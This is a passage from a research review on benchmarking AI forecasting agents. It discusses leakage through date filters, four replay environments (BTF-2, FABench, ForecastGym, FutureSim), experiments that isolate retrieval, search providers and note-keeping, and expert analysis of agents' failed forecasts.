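The filters failed for different reasons. Exa removed results dated after the cutoff but let through the 61% of results that had no date. Serper, which supplies Google's results, still returned some dated after the cutoff. Tavily attaches no dates, so nobody can check its filter. A language model judged which results revealed the outcome, and it also flagged 10% of questions in the live recordings. Most of those were false alarms or cases where the outcome was already public, so the judge's errors explain only a small part of the leakage.

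Forty-four of the 60 questions were about sports or culture, where a single later page, such as one with the final score, can reveal the answer. Other subjects may leak less. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025) estimated that only about 1.65% of their system's search results contained later information. Removing every suspect forecast, including many harmless ones, did not change the system's score on ForecastBench questions much.

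A low leak rate per result may still be unsafe. If an agent sees 50 results for a question and each has an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, there is about a 56% chance that at least one does. The age of the question also matters. In El Lahib and colleagues' Google results, 46% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021, and 27% when it was in 2025. A filter that looks adequate soon after the forecast date may be much worse a few years later.

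### Four ways to rebuild the past

Four recent tests replace or supplement the date filter. They differ in when the evidence was collected and whether the agent can run its own searches.

| Test | When the questions were written | Evidence | Agent chooses its searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | Before the outcomes | About 10,100 scraped web pages per question | Yes |
| FABench | Mostly afterwards | 20.1 million archived news pages and screened web search | Yes |
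| ForecastGym | Before the outcomes | 131,000 recorded search results | No |
| FutureSim | Afterwards, from news reports | 7.4 million archived news articles | Yes |

For BTF-2, FutureSearch wrote the questions in October 2025 and scraped pages for each one while the outcome was unknown. The agent searches this collection through a tool called RetroSearch. According to FutureSearch, RetroSearch sends the agent's query to live Google search, discards every page that is not in the stored collection, and has a small language model write new previews from the stored text. The agent then gets the results in Google's usual format.

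The agent cannot see later edits to a page, and nobody could have chosen the questions with the answers in mind. But today's Google still ranks the search results, so a page that later events made prominent can appear near the top. FutureSearch described the offline pages as "guaranteeing no leakage of the future", which is fair for their text but too strong for the ranking. The same search can also give different results next month.

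An agent can't access anything the original crawl missed. These gaps may not matter much. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Research Bench* that agents using RetroSearch performed about as well as agents on the live web across 89 research tasks. But those tasks had known answers, so it was probably easier to predict which pages an agent would need.

In FABench, half of the search results come from an archive of English-language news pages, all captured before 1 July 2026, and old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. A keyword-matching formula ranks them using only the archive's text, so neither the pages nor their order can reflect later information.

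The other half comes from live web search. The environment downloads each page and passes it to a language model that is given the forecast date but not the question or the answer. This model removes sidebars and advertisements. If the remaining text contains information from after the forecast date, or if its timing is unclear, the agent does not receive the page. It does not receive Google's title or preview either.

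Hiding the answer from the reviewer keeps it from withholding good evidence just because that evidence matches the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe another system, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter is given the outcome. The filter withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the result.

FABench's reviewer withheld 16% of pages in the runs that used only web search. When it examined 3,087 pages again with more reasoning effort, it found later information in just 14 that it had first let through. That is encouraging, but the second check used the same model and could have missed the same things. Pages also reach the reviewer through Google's search results, so later events can influence which ones it sees.

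Some indirect evidence suggests that little information about the outcome gets through the screening. Models scored at most 1.5 Brier Index points higher with only the screened web than with only the archive. If the web pages were otherwise at least as useful as the archive, leakage added at most 1.5 points.

Agents have more freedom in FABench than in BTF-2 because they can look for pages that nobody thought to collect. But they lose a whole page if someone has updated one paragraph. For example, the missile database would have been legitimate evidence in 2021, but a strict reviewer would now have to withhold it.

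For ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues took 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market, in September 2026. Every two days, a language model wrote up to four searches for each question, covering the latest news, how often similar events happen, why the likely outcome might not happen, and the source that would settle the question. Four search services ran the searches, with up to two follow-up searches each, and the researchers stored the results.

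After the questions settled, forecasting models read these recordings in order. This removes leakage through page text and ranking, because everything in the recordings was available at the time. As a precaution, the replay hides the few results with a future date, which are usually previews labelled with the date of a match. It also hides the market's price. The remaining risk is that a model learned the outcome in training.

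The drawback is that the agent cannot run its own searches, even to follow up a promising lead. It reads what a different model found, mostly as excerpts. ForecastGym therefore isolates how models use evidence and does not test how they find it. Anyone who wants to test a new search strategy has to make a new recording while the questions are still open.

FutureSim starts an agent on a simulated 24 December 2025 and moves it forward a day at a time until late March. Each day, new articles enter the agent's archive and some questions resolve, so it can revise its forecasts and learn from its mistakes. The agent can search the archive freely, but the software blocks the internet and every article dated after the simulated day. The search tool matches text by meaning, using a model whose training ended in mid-2025, so the model cannot have learned associations from the events of 2026.

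That fixes the leaks in pages and ranking, but the questions come from Al Jazeera articles about what happened. Goel and colleagues started with more than 10,000 articles and kept 330 questions. They dropped one that asked which country a health agency would review for measles alongside the United States, because a model with web search judged that public evidence already made the answer, Mexico, clear in November 2025.

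Filtering cannot remove every clue a question contains about its answer. One question asks who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister, which implies that somebody will be. Goel and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points by putting probability on answers such as "no new appointment". That might have been sensible for a real forecaster, but it rarely improves the score when each question comes from an article containing its answer.

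Goel and colleagues also removed questions that models could answer confidently from information available in June 2025. This eliminated stale questions along with ones whose outcomes were predictable, so surprises are probably more common in FutureSim than in real life. Its scores may therefore understate how well agents forecast.

The agent also has to work from news alone. On the Nepal question, GPT-5.5's forecasts moved in the same direction as the market but slightly later, which Goel and colleagues attribute partly to the agent's lack of access to social media posts.

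### Why a fixed set expires

Freezing the web pages does not keep outcomes out of a newer model's training data, so BTF-2 began to go out of date within months, as Halawi's test had. Its questions resolved by the end of December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 has a training cutoff of January 2026. Liptay and colleagues checked that model for leakage, found some, and concluded that they could not evaluate it on BTF-2.

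The set is still useful for comparing models with cutoffs before October 2025, but most developers now want to test models with later cutoffs. FutureSearch also cannot produce a replacement for an arbitrary past date, because it has to scrape the pages while the questions are open.

FABench's organisers can make a new set for any past date that their news archive covers. They built one for 1 March 2026 before the July set. Even so, the usable period is short. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, has a stated cutoff of June 2026, so a forecast date of 1 July leaves almost no margin. Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of a few months.

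Wang and colleagues argue that no model seems to have known the answers, because the best score without tools was only 55.0 on the Brier Index. A score that low rules out widespread memorization, but not a vague memory of some outcomes. Opus 5.5, which had the best score, also had the latest stated cutoff. It may be a better forecaster or have more recent knowledge, and Zhang and Stadie show that scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

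BTF-3 has the same problem with Claude Opus 5, because the model's stated cutoff is May 2026 and the questions have forecast dates in late April and May. FutureSearch tested the model's recall and also found that its lead was not largest on questions that resolved soon after the cutoff. Opus 5 made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models, and in its biggest wins it relied on sources from before the forecast date. These checks make substantial leakage unlikely. FutureSearch acknowledges that Opus 5 may still benefit from having more of that spring's news in its training data, which could guide its searches.

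ForecastGym has the strictest rule, ranking a model only on questions that opened after the model's release. When GPT-6.1 Sol came out after the first set of questions had resolved, Tao and colleagues reported its score but left it out of the ranking. Ranking a new model therefore requires making new recordings and waiting for their questions to resolve.

A question set can also become less reliable with repeated use, because a team that tests hundreds of changes on it will keep some that helped only by luck. FutureSearch recognises this risk and uses live tournaments as the final check on agents it has developed through replays.

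## Experiments that vary one component at a time

Because researchers can ask the same questions repeatedly in a replay, they can vary one part of an agent, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. This is the most direct way to find out whether retrieval, tool use, reasoning and judgment each affect a forecasting score. The existing experiments provide the most evidence about retrieval. Reasoning and judgment usually vary together because both happen inside the model, and few experiments isolate any tool besides search.

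### Own research against supplied research

Liptay and colleagues tested the same models on BTF-2's 1,417 questions both as agents that did their own research and with research supplied to them. The agents had a search tool, a page reader and a short prompt without forecasting advice. For each question, a typical agent made 10 to 20 tool calls, saw 50 to 300 search previews, read 5 to 20 pages in full and cost 15 to 50 cents.

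In the second condition, the models could not search and instead received summaries of research that GPT-5 had done on the live web in October 2025 for Bosse and colleagues. Every model read the same text, so differences in their scores came from how they reasoned about it and turned it into a probability.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, supplied summaries | Discrimination, own research | Discrimination, supplied summaries |
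|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 0.073 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.039 | 0.056 |

Opus led Gemini by 0.012 when both did their own research and trailed it by 0.012 when both forecast from the same summaries. Liptay and colleagues give no interval for the second gap, but judging by their other comparisons, it is about three standard errors. Opus's lead therefore seems to have come from its research, since Gemini made better use of the same evidence.

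Only Opus did clearly worse with the supplied research, although Liptay and colleagues write that the agents did significantly worse. GPT-5.4 did worse by 0.005, while Gemini and Grok did very slightly better. The supplied summaries, written by GPT-5, were apparently less useful than what Opus found itself and about as useful as what the other agents found.

GPT-5.4's results show why it helps to separate the two abilities. Working from the summaries, it discriminated between questions much better than it had after its own research, and almost as well as Gemini did. It still scored 0.015 worse than Gemini, almost entirely because of poor calibration, so better research alone would not have been enough to match Gemini's score. GPT-5.4's calibration error rose from 0.010 after its own research to 0.026 with the summaries, and Liptay and colleagues don't know why.

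Some of Opus's loss may come from differences between the two conditions other than who did the research. An agent that searches can reason between searches and open whole pages, while a summary omits detail. The agents also searched frozen pages, whereas GPT-5 had used the live web. A cleaner experiment would give each model's research notes to all the others.

Changing the prompt also had a large effect on Gemini's score. When Gemini received the summaries with Bosse and colleagues' longer prompt, which contains forecasting advice, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.129 (95% interval for the difference 0.006 to 0.018). This improvement is as large as the gap between the two best agents. Opus scored 0.131 with either prompt when it did its own research. The most accurate forecasts from a single model therefore came from Gemini when it was given GPT-5's research and advice written by people.

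Luck in individual runs is unlikely to explain these results. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent twice on 1,367 of the questions, and it scored 0.130 both times. Forecasts for individual questions were less stable. When the same agent was run eight times on 200 difficult questions, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50% for 38% of the questions.

### Answering with and without search

Wang and colleagues ran a more basic test of retrieval by comparing models with and without it. They gave eight models the FABench questions in four settings: without tools, with the news archive, with the screened web, and with both sources. Every model had a higher Brier Index in all three search settings than without tools. With both sources, the average gain was 3.4 points, equivalent to about 0.03 in Brier score.

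| Model | Brier Index without tools | Brier Index with both sources | Gain | Pages read per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 57.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 56.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
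| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 51.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Models that read more pages generally gained more from tools, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 means the two orderings match exactly). The rank correlation between a model's accuracy without tools and its gain was only 0.24. Wang and colleagues conclude that the amount of research a model does affects its ranking more than its prior knowledge does.

Eight models are too few to show that prior knowledge matters less than page reading. The correlation of 0.24 for knowledge is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so knowledge could still matter a lot. The link with page reading is better supported, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.97, but each model set its own amount of reading, and models that are better at research may read more.

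Results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that most of the gain came from a few searches and their short previews, rather than from reading pages. With only the archive, it read 0.4 pages per question and gained 3.2 points. With both sources, it read about ten times as many pages and gained 4.1 points. To directly measure the value of reading, researchers would have to vary a limit on the number of pages the model can read.

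Giving agents two sources instead of one made little difference. If agents picked out the better source on each question, their forecasts with both should usually beat their forecasts with either one alone. Wang and colleagues looked at 1,308 cases in which a model's forecasts with the archive, the web and both had three different squared errors. The forecast made with both sources was the best of the three in 32% of cases, second in 36% and worst in 32%, which is about what a third run with the same information would produce. For six of the eight models, the average of the archive and web forecasts scored at least as well as the forecast made with both sources.

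Search also helped much more on some topics than others. With both sources, the average gain was 6.3 points on technology questions, 4.3 on finance and 2.7 on the economy, but only 0.6 on sports. Scores on geopolitics fell by 0.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that technology questions often ask whether an announced event will happen on schedule, which a company's own pages can help answer, while geopolitical news is largely commentary and competing predictions. Their explanation is plausible, but there were only 15 geopolitics questions.

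Search does not always help. On an earlier FABench set of 232 questions posed as of 1 March 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without tools, 52.6 with the archive and about 53.6 with the screened web. The same model gained more than four points with search on the July questions. Wang and colleagues used an older version of the environment for the March set and allowed only 20 tool calls per question, so either the questions or the setup could explain the difference. On 300 Polymarket questions, also from March, three other models gained between 0.5 and 2.3 points from the archive.

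In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger group of 12 models on 230 past events, with and without tools for searching, reading and running Python code. The models forecast each event on several successive dates. The tools lowered the Brier score of all 12. With tools, the average score also improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while forecasts without tools stayed flat, as expected if the agents were using new information. These scores are not comparable with those above, because most of the events have more than two possible answers.

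### Changing the search service

An agent's results also depend on which search service it uses. Tao and colleagues isolated this effect in ForecastGym by having Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast the same 144 questions from four sets of recorded search results. They then compared Gemini with three other models that read the results from one of the services, Tavily. These are the Brier scores of the last forecast on each question.

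| Gemini 3.8 Flash reading results from | Brier score | Model reading Tavily's results | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.212 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Exa | 0.213 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| Tavily | 0.218 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.220 |
| Serper | 0.255 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |

The search services differ by up to 0.043 and the models by up to 0.027. Each range is mostly due to one weak performer. Without Serper, the services are within 0.006 of one another, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the models are within 0.003. The results show that a poor search service can hurt performance at least as much as a poor model, but they don't show that choosing between good services matters more than choosing between good models.

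Serper's disadvantage may also be specific to this test. Serper returns Google's ranked results, while Tavily and Parallel return page content or excerpts chosen for the query. ForecastGym has no page reader, so a model that received a short preview could not open the full page. Giving the models a page reader might remove much of the difference.

The services returned mostly different pages from the same queries, and about four in five of the web addresses in the combined results appeared in only one service's results. When the models worked without notes, all four scored better with Exa's results than with Tavily's, but only Claude Sonnet 5 improved significantly. Its gain brought it close to the others and changed the order of the models. A ranking of models based on one search service may therefore not hold for another.

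An agent's search method can matter as much as its search provider. Wang and colleagues report that AIA Forecaster's developers found almost no benefit from a fixed search with a weak provider, but a marked benefit from letting the agent direct its own searches.

### Why BTF-2 separates models and ForecastGym hardly does

BTF-2 clearly ranked four agents, while three of the four models in ForecastGym were practically tied. The number of questions explains much of the difference. BTF-2 has almost ten times as many, so its standard errors should be about a third as large. When models read the same summaries in BTF-2, the intervals around their differences extended 0.006 to 0.009 in each direction. With ForecastGym's 144 questions, they would extend about 0.02 to 0.03, and a gap of 0.012, like the one between Opus and Gemini, would be too small to distinguish from chance.

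The tests also differ in which abilities affect the score. In BTF-2's main comparison, each agent chooses its own searches and pages, while in ForecastGym a separate model plans the searches and all the forecasters read the results. In BTF-2, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.034 when they did their own research and 0.022 when they all used the same summaries.

ForecastGym's questions may also give skilled forecasters less of an advantage. Good and bad forecasters will get similar scores if the available evidence is little help in predicting an outcome. Tao and colleagues excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%, and 109 of their 150 questions are about sports or culture. The best of the four models had a squared error only about 13% lower than that of a forecaster whose forecast for every question was the overall share of Yes answers. In BTF-2, the best agent's error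 was about a third lower.

A near tie in ForecastGym is therefore weak evidence that the models have similar judgment. In BTF-2, much of the difference between agents came from research, so their clear order doesn't prove that they differ greatly in judgment.

### Keeping notes

Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast the same question several times and varied what it could see from its previous forecasts. In the standard version, it saw its last probability and explanation, along with notes that it rewrote each time.

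| What the model could use besides the newest results | Average Brier score | Average change between forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Last forecast, explanation and notes | 0.228 | 4.5 points |
| Last forecast and explanation | 0.232 | 4.9 points |
| All earlier results, reread in full | 0.232 | 5.9 points |
| Nothing | 0.237 | 8.4 points |
| Keyword search of all results so far, instead of a full reading | 0.241 | 7.5 points |

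Keeping notes mainly made the forecasts steadier. Without memory, the model changed its probability almost twice as much from one date to the next, and its average score was worse by 0.010 (interval 0.002 to 0.018). Notes were not significantly better than rereading everything, but they halved the amount of text the model had to process. They could also preserve a mistake, as they did before a Norwegian interest-rate decision. All four models kept notes that stressed softer inflation and became less confident of a rise, but the bank then raised rates.

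Ye and colleagues found that letting agents carry a notebook from one date to the next cut research costs by a median of 24% but improved the Brier score of only 6 of their 12 models.

Notes can also help within a single research session, where an agent may lose track of what it has read. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had an agent update a short record after every step with a probability, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, keeping this record raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 the index fell by 0.4, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect.

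Almost all of the benefit was on prediction-market questions, for which the agent received the market price. Without the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on these, while copying the price would have scored 81.5. With the record, it scored 84.2. Without a running summary, the model may have moved too far from a good starting estimate in response to its latest search results. Five runs on the same market question agreed much more closely when the Gemini models kept the record, which fits this explanation. But Murphy points out that the record may also have led to better searches, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of retrieval from that of judgment.

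### Splitting questions into smaller ones

Forecasters often break a hard question into parts. Bosse and colleagues tested this on 500 questions. An agent wrote three to five subquestions for each, GPT-5 researched and forecast them, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast from the original research and these answers. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

The improvement from adding subquestions falls just short of statistical significance, although Bosse and colleagues call it significant. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of resamples, which misses even a one-sided 95% threshold. GPT-5 also researched the subquestions two days after the main questions, so the final forecasts could draw on slightly newer information as well as more research. A fairer comparison would do the same amount of extra research on the original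 question, on the same day as the subquestion research.

The extra research seems to have helped because the subquestions led Gemini to more sensible probabilities, rather than because the forecasts became more informative. Calibration error improved from 0.026 to 0.008, but discrimination fell from 0.091 to 0.083, and it should have risen if later news had been responsible. More sensible probabilities would be an improvement in judgment, although 500 questions are not enough to be sure.

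### What FutureX adds

*FutureX* tried to separate planning, search and reasoning with its four difficulty levels, which are weighted 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% from easiest to hardest. The team gave the two lowest levels little weight because those levels did not distinguish well between strong and weak models.

The levels separate abilities only roughly, because questions at the two highest levels also don't list the possible answers. When search helps more at the third level, it may be because the agent has to find the possible answers, not because the future is harder to predict. *FutureX* also scores answers instead of probabilities. On a single-choice question, an agent gets the same credit whether it is barely confident or certain, so the test measures little of the agent's judgment, in the sense of weighing evidence to reach a probability.

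To study planning, the team looked at the records of SmolAgent, an open-source agent framework, running with six models. SmolAgent writes a plan before it searches. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the plans from 0 to 10 on how comprehensive they were, how reliable their sources were and how easily an agent could carry them out. It was not told which model wrote each plan. For a question about the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, GPT-4.1 planned to look up specific risks and the prices of options. Qwen3-32B included Reddit and Twitter among its sources. DeepSeek V3 gave its final answer in the plan, before doing any research.

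The team then used a regression to relate these ratings to scores on the two lowest levels. More tool calls, more reliable sources and more comprehensive plans were associated with higher scores, while longer reasoning by the main agent was associated with lower ones. These associations don't show that better planning causes better forecasts. A stronger model may write better plans, make more tool calls and forecast better for separate reasons, and the main agent may simply reason longer on hard questions. The same problem affects the team's finding that Grok-4, the best system overall, also made the most searches.

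The most useful experiment in *FutureX* tests search almost by itself. The team took 30 questions from the two lowest levels and asked them again a week after the answers were known, so agents only had to find out what had happened. Grok-4 did best. Tencent's Hunyuan also did well, but it had done much worse on the same questions before the outcomes were known. The team took this as a sign that Hunyuan could search but was weak at reasoning.

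The team ran six models in SmolAgent with the same search service, so they could also see how much the results depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better once the answers were available. The others improved little, and some got worse. A search tool evidently isn't enough if the model can't use it well.

However, with only thirty questions, the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Looking up a published result is also easier to define than finding evidence about something that has not happened. An agent could be good at the first task and still fail to identify which documents would help with the second.

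These results are from the summer of 2025, and the models are now several generations old. *FutureX* was still running weekly rounds in September 2026, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). The levels and weights were unchanged in March, when *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) used them. But the rounds have become much smaller. Tao and colleagues counted 80 questions in one September release, compared with about 500 a week in 2025.

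The leaders have changed too. Wang and colleagues report that MiroFlow, a general framework for research agents, was at the top in late 2025. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that by May 2026 *FutureX* also published an eight-week ranking, because results varied visibly from week to week. The ranking estimates each system's strength from its results against the others and includes only agent frameworks that took part in at least three rounds. It should be more reliable than a single week's scores, but because it compares whole systems, it can't show whether the 2025 findings about planning and search still hold.

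Metaculus' surveys of bot developers, which found no feature clearly linked to performance, have a similar limitation. The effect of the search provider is especially hard to assess this way, because developers who pay for a better one may also use a better model and spend more time on the rest of the bot.

### Tools other than search

In BTF-2 and FABench, an agent's only tools are a search engine and a page reader, so those experiments cannot separate the effect of tool use from that of retrieval. To show that tool use matters separately, researchers would have to compare an agent that can only search and read with the same agent given code, databases or some other tool.

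*MIRAI* (2024) was an early test of such tools. Agents forecast international events by writing code to query a database of past events and news. The models had difficulty writing correct code and reasoning about events with many dates and participants. The available functions mostly counted and listed events, and the test included only a few models. Models have since become far better at programming, so those failures are weak evidence about current agents. But they show that an agent can fail because it can't operate its tools, even when the data it needs are available.

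Newer tests give agents more tools but don't isolate the tools' effects. Ye and colleagues' agents can run Python to calculate how often similar events occur or to simulate outcomes. Their main comparison adds search, page reading and Python all at once, so it doesn't show whether Python helped. Murphy's agent can download past stock prices and other data series for ForecastBench's dataset questions. It scored 62.7 on the Brier Index on those questions, compared with 58.3 for a baseline that uses only past frequencies and no language model. Murphy's record of evidence accounted for less than a point of that difference. The rest could have come from the data tools, web search or the model's reasoning.

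*CastWorld* (2026) varies the tools available to agents that predict how a series of numbers will continue. It reduced the tool catalogue to about 70%, 50% and 30% of its full size. Accuracy fell on some tasks but improved on one about web audiences, so more tools don't guarantee a better forecast. Every version kept the tools for making and checking a forecast, along with four built-in forecasting methods, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would do without these essentials. Removing background information had a clearer effect. Agents made the smallest errors when they had both related measurements and news of events. The measurements helped more with physical processes, and the news helped more with retail sales.

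Code may be most useful for questions about regular data. Xu and colleagues describe SEA-TS, a system that writes forecasting programs, tests them on data it has set aside and revises the ones that do badly. A program that forecasts monthly sales can be tested this way on many past months. A question about whether two governments will sign a treaty usually lacks that much past data, so code may only be able to calculate a rough base rate.

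Better tools may also raise scores on ordinary forecasting questions. Bosse and colleagues found that agents had trouble filling in search forms, clicking to load data and extracting values from long PDF files. In ForecastGym, some of the information missing from ordinary search results was in sales trackers, streaming counts and data dashboards. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000, but actual sales were 61,000. An agent with current sales data might have predicted the higher figure, while better reasoning about the same search results probably would not have helped.

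## What agents' research records show

An agent's research record can help explain why it got a particular question wrong, whereas experiments that change one component show that component's average effect. The record contains the searches the agent ran, the pages it opened, the notes it made and the explanation it gave with its forecast.

Researchers who have read agents' research records disagree about what agents do badly. Reviews of BTF-2 and FABench emphasise mistakes in how agents weigh evidence, while ForecastGym's review attributes more of the mistakes to information that never reached the model.

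### Expert review of weak forecasts

Liptay and colleagues had expert human forecasters read records from Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate single agent on BTF-2, for 130 questions. These were roughly the 5% of questions with Opus's worst scores and the 5% on which it did worst relative to a stronger system the team had built. The stronger system had a Brier score of 0.119 on 1,367 questions, compared with 0.130 for Opus.

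The experts judged most of the 130 forecasts good despite their bad scores, because a good forecast can score badly when an unlikely event happens. In 24 they found a significant strategic error, meaning one an expert forecaster would be unlikely to make. Liptay and colleagues also reran the agent and kept only errors it made both times.

Some of these errors concerned forecasting technique. The agent would show that the most extreme version of an outcome was unlikely, then give too little weight to a milder version. It relied on past frequencies after something had disrupted the process that produced them. Sometimes it reached a good forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative one.

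In its other errors, the agent misjudged whether political or business leaders would do what they had said, or misunderstood their incentives. Liptay and colleagues call these the dominant failures but don't give a count for each type. They acknowledge that the mix of questions may partly explain why these failures dominate, since BTF-2 has many questions about policy and diplomacy, where leaders' intentions matter most.

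### A strike threat in Nigeria

One question was whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike lasting at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October. The rules excluded strikes that started before the 15th, so the answer would be Yes only if the union declared a new strike.

The agent first searched broadly for news of the strike. In an early note, it wrongly concluded that the current strike already met the conditions, but it later noticed the start date and corrected the mistake. It then looked for signs of what would follow the warning strike and found a threat from the union's president, Chris Piwuna, that the next phase "will be total and there will be ...".

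The agent had also noted reasons for doubt. The union had reported progress on five of its seven demands. It planned to meet again after the two weeks, and would escalate only if the government had not addressed its demands. In its final explanation, the agent mentioned the progress but left out the condition for escalating. It relied mainly on the union's planned sequence of an ultimatum, a warning strike and an indefinite strike, and added that recent warning strikes had mostly led to indefinite ones. The agent gave a probability of 72%, and 75% in a second run.

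The explanation for the 72% forecast described the situation as of 21 October. The next day, the union suspended the warning strike and gave the government a month. The union's national office later denied rumours of an indefinite strike from 21 November. On 23 December the two sides signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise. No qualifying strike took place, so the forecast had a squared error of 0.52.

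The stronger system gave a probability of 30%, for an error of 0.09. It had found that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike, and that universities close for Christmas. It also identified a four-week ultimatum from the national labour federation as a way for the union to wait without appearing to back down.

Liptay and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook a bargaining move for a commitment. They are probably right, but the warning signs were less clear than they suggest. In the remark they describe as an explicit hedge, Piwuna said the union would meet to "decide when to begin" an indefinite strike, not whether to begin one. Many branches had also just voted to continue. The agent's clearer mistake was not considering the union's usual waiting period or the academic calendar, both of which made a new strike before the deadline less likely.

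Another case shows that similar wrong forecasts can come from different mistakes. The question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on the circular economy by the end of 2025. Opus ran 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and gave 30%. None of the searches mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, so the agent missed the decisive fact that hosting the summit gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill. In a second run, the agent found information about the summit but gave it too little weight and forecast 35%. The stronger system emphasised the summit and gave 70%. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

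### What the better explanations dwell on

Liptay and colleagues also compared different agents' explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked ten themes by their prominence in each explanation. The themes come from CHAMPS KNOW, a set of principles for training human forecasters based on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. The table shows how often some of the themes ranked in the top three.

| Theme | Stronger system | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
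|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the forecast could turn out wrong | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Unlikely shocks | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Powerful people and their aims | 43.2% | 33.6% | 37.4% | 16.4% |
| Gathering information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |

The more accurate system's explanations focused much more on how it might be wrong. The table exaggerates this difference, however, because every explanation has exactly three top themes. The more accurate system's explanations are structured differently and give less prominence to information gathering, so other themes reach the top three more often. Liptay and colleagues leave information gathering and one other theme out of their main chart, but this does not remove the effect on the remaining themes.

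A rough correction is to remove both themes and recalculate the others' shares of the remaining top-three places. Possible errors then take up about 15% of the places for the stronger system and 5% for Opus. The difference is still large, at threefold instead of fourfold.

It is less certain that this habit of writing about possible errors improves forecasts. Liptay and colleagues list averaging several runs and correcting biases in the explanations among their methods for improving accuracy, so the extra text may be a by-product of how they built the system. They could test the habit by adding only that step to an ordinary agent, although they warn that an agent told to pay attention to something may not do so.

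In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score more than 55,000 explanations written by people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. A score combining these patterns had a correlation of 0.51 with a person's accuracy over a season, but only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. On the forecasts that human raters also judged, their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model-based score. The raters strongly favoured longer explanations, although length was essentially unrelated to accuracy. If the same is true of agents, comparing many explanations is more reliable than a reader's impression of a few.

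### When search helped and when it misled

Wang and colleagues averaged the eight models' Brier scores on each FABench question and checked whether the average was worse than the score of a constant 50% forecast. They did this for forecasts without tools and for forecasts with both search sources.

| | With search: no worse than 50% | With search: worse than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Without search: no worse than 50% | 159 questions | 11 questions |
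| Without search: worse than 50% | 41 questions | 76 questions |

Retrieval corrected 41 questions and misled the models on 11. On 28 of the 76 that stayed bad, no model beat a 50% forecast.

Some of those 76 must be bad luck rather than mistakes, and some outcomes may have been unpredictable. With search, the models did worse than a 50% forecast would have on 87 of the 287 questions, or 30%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gave 70% to the more likely outcome would also do worse on 30% of questions.

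Wang and colleagues traced the research on eight questions from an earlier run and described four of them. In one, searching corrected the models' forecasts. Without tools, models gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July 2026, because it had held that rate for a long time. With search, they found a split vote on the rate committee, guidance from the governor and rising inflation. Every model then gave at most 30%, and the bank raised the rate.

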